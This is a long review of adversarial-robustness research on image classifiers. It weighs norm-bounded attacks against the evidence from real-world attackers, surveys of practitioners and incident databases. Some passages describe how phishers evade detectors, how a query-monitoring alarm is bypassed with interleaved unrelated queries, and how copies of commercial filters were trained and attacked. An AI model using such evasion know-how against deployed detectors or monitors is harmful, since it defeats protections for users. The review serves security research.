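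An input whose strong feature points to $+1$ while its faint features point to $-1$ may be a $+1$ input that the $\ell_\infty$ attacker has altered or a $-1$ input that the $\ell_1$ attacker has altered. The two look identical, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. A classifier's accuracies against these two attackers therefore add up to at most 100%, and their average is at most 50%, no better than random guessing.

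Real photographs are more complex than the data assumed in the proof, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledged. On CIFAR-10, training against both norms lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. The proof shows that a conflict between norms can be unavoidable, but experiments are needed to measure its size in practice.

### Attacks that nobody trained against

Training against two known attacks still assumes that the defender knows which attacks to expect. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore tested networks on alterations they had not been trained on. They used photographs from 100 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large standard image collection.

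Five of the six test attacks warped the picture, changed the coefficients of its JPEG compression, or added fog, snow or a striped texture. The fog and snow attacks searched for the version that would do the most damage. The sixth attack was bounded in the $\ell_1$ norm.

To compare weak and strong attacks, Kang's team ran each one at six strengths. They added up a network's accuracies and divided the sum by the best result from networks trained against that attack. A score of 100 means the network did as well as those trained against the attack. The next table shows how the average score over the six attacks changed as the team raised the $\ell_\infty$ training budget.

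| $\ell_\infty$ training budget (brightness levels) | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score against $\ell_\infty$ | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

These results support both sides of the relevance debate. Training with a budget of one brightness level more than doubled the score against unfamiliar attacks and lowered ordinary accuracy by half a point. Raising the budget beyond about eight levels kept improving the $\ell_\infty$ score but made the network worse at everything else. The network trained at 16 levels had the best $\ell_\infty$ score of the six, so measuring only $\ell_\infty$ robustness would have hidden this decline.

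Training against $\ell_2$ gave a higher average score, 50.7. Adding $\ell_\infty$ training raised it only to 50.9 and doubled the computation. Methods that involve no attacks helped less. A network trained with AugMix, which uses random mixtures of altered images, scored 23.2, compared with 13.2 for a similar network trained without it. Norm-bounded training was the best general defence that Kang and colleagues tried in 2019, but it was still a weak one.

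That ranking did not hold when Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) later rewrote the paper under the same title, with eight main attacks, all 1,000 ImageNet categories and networks published as late as 2023. They reported plain accuracy averaged over the eight attacks. A ResNet-50, a standard network from the mid-2010s, scored 1.6% after ordinary training, 10.0% after $\ell_\infty$ training at 8/255 and 13.9% after $\ell_2$ training. DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabelled pictures with no adversarial training, scored about 27%. A large ConvNeXt V2 scored 19.2%, but 0% under an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attack at 4/255.

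The newer networks are also larger and were trained on more data, so these comparisons don't isolate a single cause. They still count against the argument that a network must withstand tiny changes before it can withstand bigger ones, because ConvNeXt V2 fails completely on tiny changes but beats the robust ResNet-50 on the wider test. However, Kaufmann and colleagues found that $\ell_p$ robustness and robustness to their attacks were correlated across all the networks they tested.

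The most promising results came from combining methods. On CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ training at 4/255 gave 37.3% accuracy against the unfamiliar attacks, and PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, gave 15.0%. Together they gave 45.1%. Norm-bounded training seems to add something that PixMix lacks, which is a good reason to keep using it in combination with other methods.

### Ordinary changes in photographs

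Classifiers are also used on unaltered images that differ from their training data, such as photos taken in another place or with another camera. Researchers call this a natural distribution shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes carried over to natural ones.

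They began with a problem of measurement. Suppose one network scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate accuracy from robustness, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve $\beta$ through the results of ordinary networks, which predicts the shifted accuracy from the standard accuracy. They then defined

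$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)), \qquad \tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Effective robustness, $\rho$, is how much a network's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the level predicted from its standard accuracy. Relative robustness, $\tau$, is the change in accuracy on shifted data from adding a robustness method to the network. A useful method should make both positive.

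A model's accuracy on the standard test set predicted its accuracy on new collections of photographs almost perfectly, and most robustness methods gave no improvement beyond that prediction. The main exceptions were some networks trained on far more data, which did only one or two percentage points better than predicted.

Norm-bounded training did have an effect on video. Taori and colleagues tested networks on groups of neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to a person, and scored each network on its worst frame in each group. Networks trained against $\ell_p$ attacks exceeded their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But their relative robustness was negative, at $-8.5$ and $-0.7$ points respectively for ResNet-50 networks.

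Invented accuracies show how both can be true. Suppose an ordinary network gets 65% of the worst frames right. Adversarial training lowers its standard accuracy, so $\beta$ predicts 49.8% on those frames, but the trained network gets 56.5%. Then $\rho$ is $+6.7$ and $\tau$ is $-8.5$. The network has become steadier from frame to frame, but the ordinary one is still the better choice for getting correct labels.

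Adversarial training made networks much less accurate on images with some natural changes. Yin, Gilmer and others found in 2019 that it reduced accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. The training made their network less sensitive to fine-grained patterns and more sensitive to broad ones, such as the haze and low contrast of fog.

Taori and colleagues concluded that the measures of artificial robustness then in use predicted natural robustness weakly at best. They still saw value in studying artificial robustness, and named security as a reason to study adversarial examples. Their experiments are now six years old, but the main lesson, that larger and more varied training data helps more than most robustness methods, fits what Kaufmann's team later found with newer networks.

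### The norm as a stand-in for human sight

In 2018 Sharif, Bauer and Reiter pointed out that closeness in an $\ell_p$ norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike to people. The experiments with rotated pictures show why this matters in practice, since people still recognise such pictures but $\ell_\infty$ training gave almost no protection against them.

A budget that allows changes that alter an image's true label does more direct harm because it adds wrongly labeled images to training. A network that learns to keep its label everywhere within the budget also keeps it for images whose true label has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) examines this fault, called excessive invariance.

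A norm budget for digits can be large enough to change the correct label. Tramèr and Boneh used an $\ell_1$ budget of 10, which is enough to turn ten pixels from black to white. Adding a nine-pixel bar can turn a 1 into a 7, so a network that is perfectly robust at that budget would have to call some 7s 1s. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same flat grey square, so a classifier that is robust at that budget on every image would have to give all ten digits the same label.

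*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that defending a classifier against changes that should not affect its output can make it more likely to ignore changes that should. This hardly matters at the small perturbation budgets usual for colour photographs, but at a large budget a higher robustness score can indicate a worse classifier.

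Researchers can replace the norm with a distance measure closer to human sight. Kaufmann and colleagues had people check that their attacks left the content of the pictures recognisable. They then tested a method by Laidlaw and colleagues that limits the attacker by an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. On a subset of ImageNet, this method reached 26.2% accuracy against the unfamiliar attacks, compared with 22.6% for the best $\ell_p$ training. The gain is small, so a poor distance measure can explain only part of why $\ell_p$ robustness fails to carry over to other attacks.

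### Guarantees

Certified defences have an advantage over everything discussed so far, because a correct certificate rules out every attack within its radius, including those nobody has thought of. A weak attack therefore cannot make a certified defence look more robust than it is, the way one did with the digit filters.

Randomised smoothing is the certification method that makes the fewest demands on the network. It works as follows.

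1. Take any classifier and an image, and make many copies of the image, adding random normal noise with spread $\sigma$ to every value.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Return the category that wins the vote.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning category and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The proof rests on the fact that moving the image by a distance $r$ in the $\ell_2$ norm can change each converted score by at most $r/\sigma$, whatever classifier is underneath. In the worst case the winner falls by that much and the runner-up rises by that much. The winner stays ahead as long as $2r/\sigma$ is smaller than the gap, which gives the radius that Brau and colleagues set out in their tutorial:

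$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

For example, let $\sigma = 0.5$, and suppose the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "ship" and 10% as "truck". Then $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$, so no change with an $\ell_2$ size below 0.64 can alter the outcome of the vote. If the vote were 99% to 1%, the radius would be 1.16.

The exact probabilities are unknown, so the program estimates them by sampling. If all 1,000 copies agree, $p_A$ is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all 10,000 agree, the radius rises to 1.60. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability, and each classification requires thousands of runs of the network.

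The certified radii are also small. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in 2019 that their smoothed network correctly classified 49% of ImageNet test images with a guarantee at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and others raised this to 71% in 2022 by using an off-the-shelf model to denoise each noisy copy of an image before classifying it.

That was rapid progress on a hard problem, but the certified $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 is small for 224×224 images. Each image has 150,528 values, and a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by about a third of one brightness level. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with the modest budget of 4/255 can make changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 6.1, about twelve times the certified radius.

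Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid the sampling by limiting how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the limit is $L$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, then the gap between the two highest scores, divided by $L\sqrt{2}$, is a certified radius, which takes a single run of the network to compute. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a large gap of 10.2 between its two highest scores, but the gap closed within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had an answer guaranteed up to a distance of about 0.24, which is roughly one brightness level per value.

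Brau and colleagues, writing in 2026, are frank about the limits of this work:

- A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable. A network that confidently mistakes a ship for a truck gets a certificate for "truck".
- Training data helps, but with diminishing returns. In a 2025 study of CIFAR-10 by Prach and Lampert, each doubling of the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy.
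- The attention layers in transformers, the design behind today's language models, have no limit on how fast their output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of older image networks.
- A certificate is only as good as the program that computes it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found errors in one well-known certifier. In one demonstration it certified a model on 98.42% of a set of test digits at a radius of 1.58, although the model had more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificate allowed.

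None of these certificates covers a rotation or a change in fog. The proof method carries over to other threats better than the certified radii do, because it needs a distance but not necessarily a norm on pixels. In 2025 Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the same reasoning to certify text classifiers against a limited number of edits. An edit limit describes a spammer who misspells words much better than a pixel bound of 8/255 describes an attacker using a sticker.

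### What researchers learned about neural networks

Research on a toy problem can also produce knowledge. In a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told his audience to measure progress by how much they had learned rather than by how much robustness they had gained. His slides matched each year's broken defences with a lesson, such as gradient masking or the finding that adversarial examples transfer between networks, but showed only question marks for 2019. Most of the lessons were about how to test defences.

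Ilyas and colleagues altered each image in a training set slightly so that a network put it in the wrong category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, these looked like ordinary images with wrong labels. Yet a new network trained on them did far better than chance on normal test images. The alterations therefore contained patterns that help predict the category, though people can't see them.

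This changed how many researchers understood adversarial examples. An attack on such a network may work by altering information that the network was right to use, rather than by exploiting a flaw in its training. Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, with its strong and faint features, comes from the same line of thought.

Networks trained to withstand small perturbations rely less on patterns that people can't see, and their internal workings are easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of such networks trace the outlines of objects, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Engstrom and colleagues reconstructed recognisable images from a robust network's internal representations. In 2020 Salman and colleagues reported that robust ImageNet networks, though less accurate on ImageNet itself, were often better starting points for learning other image tasks.

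These findings hold whether or not any attacker uses small perturbations, so the relevance critique does not apply to them. It is less clear that they depended on norm-bounded attacks. Yin and colleagues filtered ImageNet pictures until they looked plain grey to a person, and a network trained on them still classified 50% correctly. This points to the same conclusion about invisible patterns without using an adversary. DINOv2 offers another way to get general-purpose features, through very large-scale training without attacks.

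Lipschitz-bounded networks also have uses outside security. Brau and colleagues list reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, making simulations of audio circuits converge, and limiting what a trained model reveals about the people in its data. Robustness research deserves only part of the credit for these uses, because some of them developed independently of it.

### Which attacks should count

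The averages in the Kaufmann experiments hide a choice that experiments of this kind cannot settle. The two robust ResNet-50 networks had the following percentage scores on each of the eight attacks.

| Attack | $\ell_\infty$-trained | $\ell_2$-trained |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG coefficients | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Warping | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood-grain rings | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Colour glitches | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Coloured polygons | 0.7 | 0.3 |
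| Coarse pixels | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Striped texture | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Average | 10.0 | 13.9 |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $\ell_2$ training as the stronger baseline because of its higher average, but nearly all of the difference comes from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the $\ell_\infty$ network averages 10.4 and the $\ell_2$ network averages 10.2, so the averages no longer support the recommendation.

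The JPEG, wood grain and coloured polygon attacks each belong in the average only if someone would use them. Kaufmann and colleagues weighted all eight attacks equally, which is reasonable when nobody has better information. Better weights would have to come from records of what people do to deployed systems.

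## What attackers do and what practitioners fear

Records of attacks on deployed machine-learning systems are scarce because companies seldom publish them and many could not recognise such an attack. The most detailed account is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Some of the team worked at companies that run or protect such systems, including Meta and Norton, and they could study usage logs that academics rarely see.

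### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a company's login page to collect passwords. One security company sells a detector that examines a screenshot of each page with several image classifiers, including one that identifies logos and another that looks for input boxes. The detector turns their results into a score, blocks or allows the clear cases, and sends the doubtful ones to human analysts. Attackers get almost no feedback, because to learn the verdict on a page they would have to subscribe to the product and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist.

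Phishing detection is a likely place to find norm-bounded attacks, if they are common anywhere, because the detector relies on image classifiers and attackers need their pages to look right to victims. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 of them as uncertain. Two of the authors looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 pages. The other pages they looked at had confused the detector because they looked unlike its training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

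| What the attacker did | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the logo or page | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Stacked or tiled several forms or images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
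| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so attackers often combined tactics. Many of the tactics stop software from reading the text in a picture, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. The changes are also easy to see. For example, one page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd", and six had neither a logo nor a company name. Almost all of the changes would exceed a budget of 8/255 many times over.

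Apruzzese and colleagues did not claim to prove that gradient methods played no part. A page that looks like the result of guesswork could have come from an optimiser, and the only sure test they could think of was asking the attacker. They concluded that an attacker with such easy methods available would hardly bother with ones that take more effort.

The sample size also limits the conclusion. If a share $p$ of all evasive pages came from gradient methods, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be $(1-p)^{100}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 3%. So even reviewers who could recognise every such page could not have ruled out a share of 3%.

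More importantly, the reviewers saw only pages that the detector was unsure about. A strong attack makes a classifier confidently wrong, and a page that the detector confidently judged safe would never have reached them. The study is therefore good evidence about attackers who partly succeed, but little evidence about any who succeed completely.

A 2021 contest shows how skilled people fully evade phishing detectors. The organisers, who worked in machine-learning security, supplied the HTML of ten phishing pages and seven detectors, each of which returned a probability that a page was phishing. Contestants could change the code in any way that left the page looking the same on screen, and had to bring every probability below 0.1. Ties went to the team that had sent the fewest queries to the detectors. Four teams achieved a perfect score, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

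The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to train a copy of the target and attack that, as academics often do. They dropped this plan when they saw that the leading team had made only a few hundred queries, because training a copy requires many more queries. They won by using their knowledge of web pages to make elaborate changes to the HTML. The contest is closer to the academic problem than the phishing logs are, because the altered page had to look unchanged, but the rules did not limit how much code a contestant could alter.

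Academic papers often measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries. The winners used the fewest, but they made their last submission on day 42, while the third-place contestant, working alone, finished on day 12. These dates exaggerate how much longer the winners needed, because they deliberately held back to watch the others. Still, a criminal who wanted results would probably have preferred the third-place method, which took 608 queries and 12 days.

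### The steps before the perturbation

In most norm-bounded papers the attacker has the model or can query it freely, but a spammer on Facebook has to get past much more than a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence, using the example of someone who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link.

1. **Automation.** The system checks whether a script is acting instead of a person. This stops anyone who sends thousands of test queries in a short time.
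2. **Access.** It checks whether the account is fake or stolen, or got its permission to post in some other improper way.
3. **Activity.** It checks whether the account behaves like an ordinary user, for example in how fast it acts and whom it contacts.
4. **Application.** It checks whether the content itself breaks the rules. Image classifiers of the kind that academics attack work mainly at this stage.

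A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer of defence blocked them. The system may ban them, remove the post, set a puzzle or do nothing for a while, and it may respond differently to the same post another time. Query-only attacks need a reliable answer to every query, so this inconsistency hinders them even when no layer recognises an attack. This description comes from inside the company, and outsiders cannot easily check how well the layers work.

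Eykholt and colleagues write that an attack on a computer system has several phases, and that evading a classifier comes somewhere in the middle. It follows reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out what the system is and how to get answers from it. They argue that academics usually assume reconnaissance away.

Their main example is an attack on hospital software, published at a leading security conference in 2023. The software examines about 82,500 requests to see patients' records, made over a week, and flags the unusual ones. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who wants to open a forbidden record and makes extra requests so that the forbidden one looks normal. An attacker who knew every request in the log hid the forbidden request 77% of the time and got all the extra requests past the software. With partial knowledge, those rates fell to 70% and 25%.

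Even an attacker with partial knowledge was assumed to have about 30% of the log, or roughly 24,750 requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe about 140 requests. The hospital's IT staff could help the attacker get the rest, but an attacker with that help could bypass the software altogether. Eykholt and colleagues chose this paper and call it representative, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

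They also tested whether a search for a small perturbation leaves traces. In most such searches the attacker sends many nearly identical images in a row, and the small budget that hides a change from people makes this series easy for a program to spot. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255, a gradient-free attack needed about 72 queries on average to find an error. They then made the system remember the last 50 queries and raise an alarm whenever a new image was within 8/255 of one of them. With this defense in place, the gradient-free attack succeeded only 24 times out of 100, and PGD succeeded 6 times out of 100.

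An attacker who knows about the alarm can avoid triggering it by sending unrelated pictures between attempts. With 35 rounds of these between attempts, PGD succeeded 25 times out of 100 against a similar alarm, and with more than 35 it nearly always succeeded. The extra queries take time and money, and a real attacker would have to guess how long the alarm's memory is. Someone who steals or trains a copy of the model can do the whole search in private without triggering the alarm. Monitoring therefore mostly gives defenders more time, but a paper on the robustness of an isolated classifier leaves out this option.

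### How much access outsiders get

How often an attacker could have the access that the papers assume depends on what companies expose. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems about this exposure. They recruited respondents between April and July 2023 through social media, professional chat groups and direct messages. Most questions concerned what an outsider could see or send, so respondents did not need to know anything about attacks.

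Three quarters of respondents (75.5%) said that outsiders had no access to the model itself, and 7.7% said that it was public. White-box evasion requires access to the model and the ability to submit inputs, and 4.1% said that outsiders had both. Another 34.6% said that outsiders could submit inputs but did not have the model, which is a query-only attacker's position. The denominators include people who skipped some of the questions, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

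The team compared the number of queries that outsiders may send with the number that published query-only attacks need, using an earlier review of 11 attack papers.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many (%) | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5 | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4 | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1 | 0 |
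| Unlimited | 15.6 | – |
| No answer | 19.1 | – |

Grosse and colleagues stress that most papers assume a number of queries in the range that respondents reported least often. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more. In total, 24.1% of respondents reported systems that allow at least 1,000 queries. Lowering the requirement to 100 queries would raise the share to 28.9%. Most of the remaining systems accept no queries at all, so a more efficient attack would not help there.

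Their respondents' data also differed from the data in the standard experiments. More than half had inputs with fewer than 1,000 features, and 27.2% had between 10 and 100, far fewer than a CIFAR-10 image has. In the weighted-sum explanation of Goodfellow and his co-authors, a deliberate change to a CIFAR-10 image has about 55 times the effect of a random one, but only 10 times the effect when the input has 100 features. Tiny changes should therefore be less dangerous in many commercial systems, though nobody in the survey tested this.

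The answers cover only the access that practitioners know about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater. A leak like the one at Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition to police forces, would not show up in a questionnaire. Their results support a modest version of the relevance critique, since the access assumed in white-box papers is rare but query-only evasion is feasible for about a third of the systems.

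### What practitioners worry about

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft had already interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Of these organisations, 22 were in sensitive fields such as banking, health care and government. Each organisation chose from a list the attack that would hurt it most.

Ten of the 28 organisations chose poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. Six chose model theft, and two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, such as altered road signs. The published counts add up to 29, but the error is too small to change the order. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse within a day. They also note that none of the organisations seemed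 to make cars or drones, which may explain the lack of interest in physical attacks.

The ranking reflects the stories people had heard as well as the dangers they faced. Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject, and of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 had no suitable tools to secure their systems. One security analyst worried about deceptive emails and malware and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

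Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021). In interviews of about 40 minutes each, participants drew their systems and marked where an attack might come. Seven doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability. One, who worked in medicine, could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the model. Four said this kind of security was someone else's job.

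Many of these companies unintentionally made attacks harder when they tried to improve quality by having people check the model's output or by retraining the model on difficult inputs. One participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen many cases of "semi-automated fraud", in which criminals exploited gaps in an AI system or the process around it, but no "systematic scientific approaches to crime".

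In a larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), 24 of 139 practitioners (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system at work. When asked for details, most described data breaches, ordinary security incidents or nothing specific. Five described an attack on machine learning as academics would define it, of which two were poisoning and three were evasion.

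In one of the three evasion cases, job applicants flooded a system to learn what worked. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. A respondent described another case of evasion when answering a different question. Users had tried out comments to find which ones set off an abuse filter, and shared the results with one another. There was no limit on how far a comment could differ from the original.

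Grosse and colleagues also asked why people thought evasion relevant or irrelevant. The most common reasons for dismissing it were that outsiders could not reach the inputs (11 answers), that the attack made no sense for the product (10), and that attackers had nothing to gain (7). Among those who took it seriously, 11 mentioned damage to the model's performance, and 6 thought it mattered but did not see it as a security problem. One of the six suspected overfitting, in which a model learns its training data too closely. These six shared the view that norm-bounded errors are worth studying for reasons other than attackers.

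Survey respondents who said they knew about adversarial machine learning rated the attacks as more serious, and the 15 respondents from IT security companies rated evasion higher than the others did. The survey data are consistent with two explanations: training helps people see a real danger, or it passes on the priorities of the academic literature.

A newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little. It covered 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Concern was associated with a background in security but not significantly with a background in machine learning. With 12 people and six statistical tests, chance could easily produce this pattern.

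In the surveys, practitioners gave evasion a low priority, although about half of the 88 security papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed were about it. The practitioners may be wrong. In 2020 most of them had no means of detecting an attack, so their lack of concern is weak evidence that no attacks took place. Their reasons are stronger evidence than their ratings, because a person who says that outsiders cannot submit inputs is describing a fact about a system.

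### What the incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms involving AI. Journalists, users and researchers contribute to it. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched it in August 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports. Searching for "evasion" returned 2 results, and searching for "adversarial machine learning" returned 6.

A keyword search of this kind would miss a newspaper article about a driver who tampered with a number plate, unless the journalist used the academic term. The database has also changed in size since then. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) gives a total of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents by March 2026. Contributors can label each incident with its technical cause and the attacker's intent, but those fields are optional and mostly empty, so no one can count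 the norm-bounded attacks by filtering on them.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compares 320 incidents involving 47 AI companies, recorded up to December 2024, with academic papers on AI security and the companies' own rules for reporting faults. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while academics and companies mostly dealt with technical weaknesses. By the paper's count, companies' rules accepted reports of adversarial examples 80% of the time and reports of jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot past its safety rules) 27% of the time. Agreeing to receive reports takes little effort, so this is only slight evidence that companies are concerned about adversarial examples.

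The database is poorly suited to finding evasion anyway. Its maintainers define an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm, and a spam message that slips past a filter seldom makes the news the way a crash, a wrongful arrest or an offensive chatbot does.

MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, keeps a catalogue closer to the subject, called ATLAS. It sorts attacks on AI by the attacker's aim and method, and includes case studies. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes its entries for evading a model and for crafting adversarial data. Siva Kumar and colleagues had asked for such a catalogue in 2020 and wanted academics to register their new attacks in it. Because ATLAS accepts researchers' demonstrations, it can't be used to count crimes.

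Eykholt and colleagues examined four of the ATLAS case studies:

- Researchers found that a misconfigured Clearview AI server exposed source code and passwords. A criminal could have used these to get information about the model and prepare an evasion attack.
- Researchers noticed that Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its filter's scores to the emails it scanned. They sent many emails, trained a copy of the filter on the scores, and used the copy to get messages past the original.
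- Researchers at Kaspersky attacked their own company's malware detector in a similar way.
- In 2018 two fraudsters in China deceived a facial recognition system used for tax. They animated high-definition photographs with a deepfake app and fed the result to the software through a modified phone that bypassed the camera.

Only the last case involved criminals, and they created moving faces rather than slightly changing a picture. The Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases are the best evidence for the other side, because they show that someone can defeat a commercial product by training a copy of its model and attacking the copy. But those cases involved emails and malware, so limits on changes to pixel brightness did not apply.

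Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study of 89 "real-world" attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, in which the type of neural network common in image recognition was among the most frequent targets. Those scenarios include both demonstrations and crimes. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) classifies at least two cases from the AI Incident Database as white-box adversarial attacks and at least four others as traditional ones. White-box attackers may make changes of any size, so the white-box cases were not necessarily norm-bounded.

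The teams led by Apruzzese and Eykholt describe evasion cases, but none is a confirmed instance of a criminal using a norm-bounded perturbation against a deployed system, though such attacks may have happened.

### Missing evidence and future attackers

Such attacks could go unrecorded for three reasons. Companies may keep quiet about incidents that embarrass them. Bieringer and colleagues approached two multinational companies for interviews, and both refused after an internal risk assessment. Companies may also fail to notice attacks, since most had no tools to detect them. Finally, small perturbations are meant to go unnoticed, so the most successful attacks would be the least likely to be recorded.

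The last of these gaps affects each kind of attack differently. If someone alters a forbidden picture to get it past a filter, other users will still see it and may report it, and the company will learn that its filter failed but not why. If an altered image only changes a score that nobody checks, no one may ever notice. Records of spam and phishing are therefore better evidence about attackers than the absence of records from, say, medical imaging.

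A common reply is that security has to prepare for attackers who do not exist yet. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that no one can rule out a powerful future attacker, but their argument is about priorities. They quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why his team should put adversarial examples first when many more common attacks already got through. Berlin also said that optimisation took a criminal far fewer resources than building a tool that could produce many different attacks with no recognisable pattern in common.

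Invented figures show where this argument holds and where it fails. Suppose that blurring a logo by hand takes five minutes and works one time in ten, so each success takes 50 minutes on average, while a gradient-based tool takes 200 hours to build and then about one minute per success. The tool saves time overall after about 245 successes, which is too many for a small gang but easy for a large operation. If defenders improve so that blurring works only one time in a hundred, each success by hand takes 500 minutes, and the tool saves time after about 24 successes.

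So the tactics in the phishing logs may reflect how weak defences were in 2022, and better defences against blurring would make gradient methods more attractive to attackers. This is a reason to study those methods in advance. But forecasts of when attackers will switch deserve caution. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. In a 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 5 of 139 practitioners described seeing poisoning or evasion.

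The reply is also not enough to justify norm-bounded research, because computing gradients and limiting the size of the change are separate choices. The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper concerns only the first. A phisher with an optimiser could use it to find the best way to crop, blur or recolour a logo, and would gain nothing by keeping every pixel within eight brightness levels of the original. Preparing for that phisher would mean training and testing classifiers on the kinds of change that victims overlook.

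## How many papers were written, and on what

If the criticism of 2018 had persuaded many researchers to leave the subject, the number of papers should have fallen, or at least stopped rising. The longest record is Carlini's list of papers about adversarial examples on arXiv, a public archive where machine-learning researchers post their work, often months before a conference publishes it. In his August talk *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini (2019) counted over 1,000 papers and put the growth at more than one a day.

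He stopped updating the list in September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, a research group there has updated it automatically since then. The group had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), a defence of research on guarantees, estimated that arXiv would hold more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness by 2024.

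| Date | Papers so far | Average per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | over 1,000 | – |
| Start of 2024 | over 8,000 (estimate) | 4.4 |
| 15 September 2025 | 13,697 | 9.1 |
| 1 September 2026 | 16,503 | 8.0 |

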